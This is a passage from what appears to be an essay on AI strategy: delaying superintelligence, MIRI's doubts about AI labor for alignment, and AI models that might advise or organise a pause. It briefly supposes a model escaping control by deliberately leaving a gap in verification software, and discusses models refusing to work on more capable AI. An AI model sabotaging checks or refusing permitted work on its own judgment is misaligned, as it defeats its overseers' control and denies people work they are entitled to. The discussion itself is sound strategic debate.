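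The AI Futures Project has built its plan, *AI 2040*, around a similar moment. In the plan, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, frontier development stops at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resumes in 2040, which would give expert-level models five years to work on safety.

Waiting for the sweet spot is risky, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because people who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment may not do so in time. Earlier restraint could also make later restraint easier by giving people practice and institutions. The record modestly supports this, since the earlier work probably lengthened some of the pauses of 2026 but didn't cause most of them.

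MIRI's leaders, as Carlsmith understands them, reject the plan more fundamentally. They expect AI labor to be unhelpful or unsafe for alignment until people make radical progress themselves, which they think will first require enhancing human intelligence. Carlsmith expects such enhancement to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains. If MIRI's leaders are right, delay is more valuable and AI labor less useful. AI models could still write verification software, but people would have to check it carefully because a model trying to escape control might deliberately leave a gap in it.

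### AI models that advise a pause

AI models themselves might argue for slowing down. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) suggests that sufficiently competent models might see that it is too dangerous for AI to improve itself, and then help people organise a pause. People could work towards this by training models to reason better about strategy.

A company would treat an AI model's refusal to work on more capable AI as a fault and train it away. It might tolerate advice more easily, because a model that gives advice still does what its users ask.

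Commenters objected that many people already understand the danger and still can't get the world to coordinate, so another competent adviser may change little. They also said that a company might train its models to play down the risks, just as it could train away refusals, and that if the models have bad aims, being better at strategy makes them more dangerous.

One reply is that AI models could give every party the same impartial advice. In a stag hunt, a shared adviser might help create the trust that both sides need. That would require a model that neither side suspects of serving its rival, and today each leading model belongs to one of the competitors.
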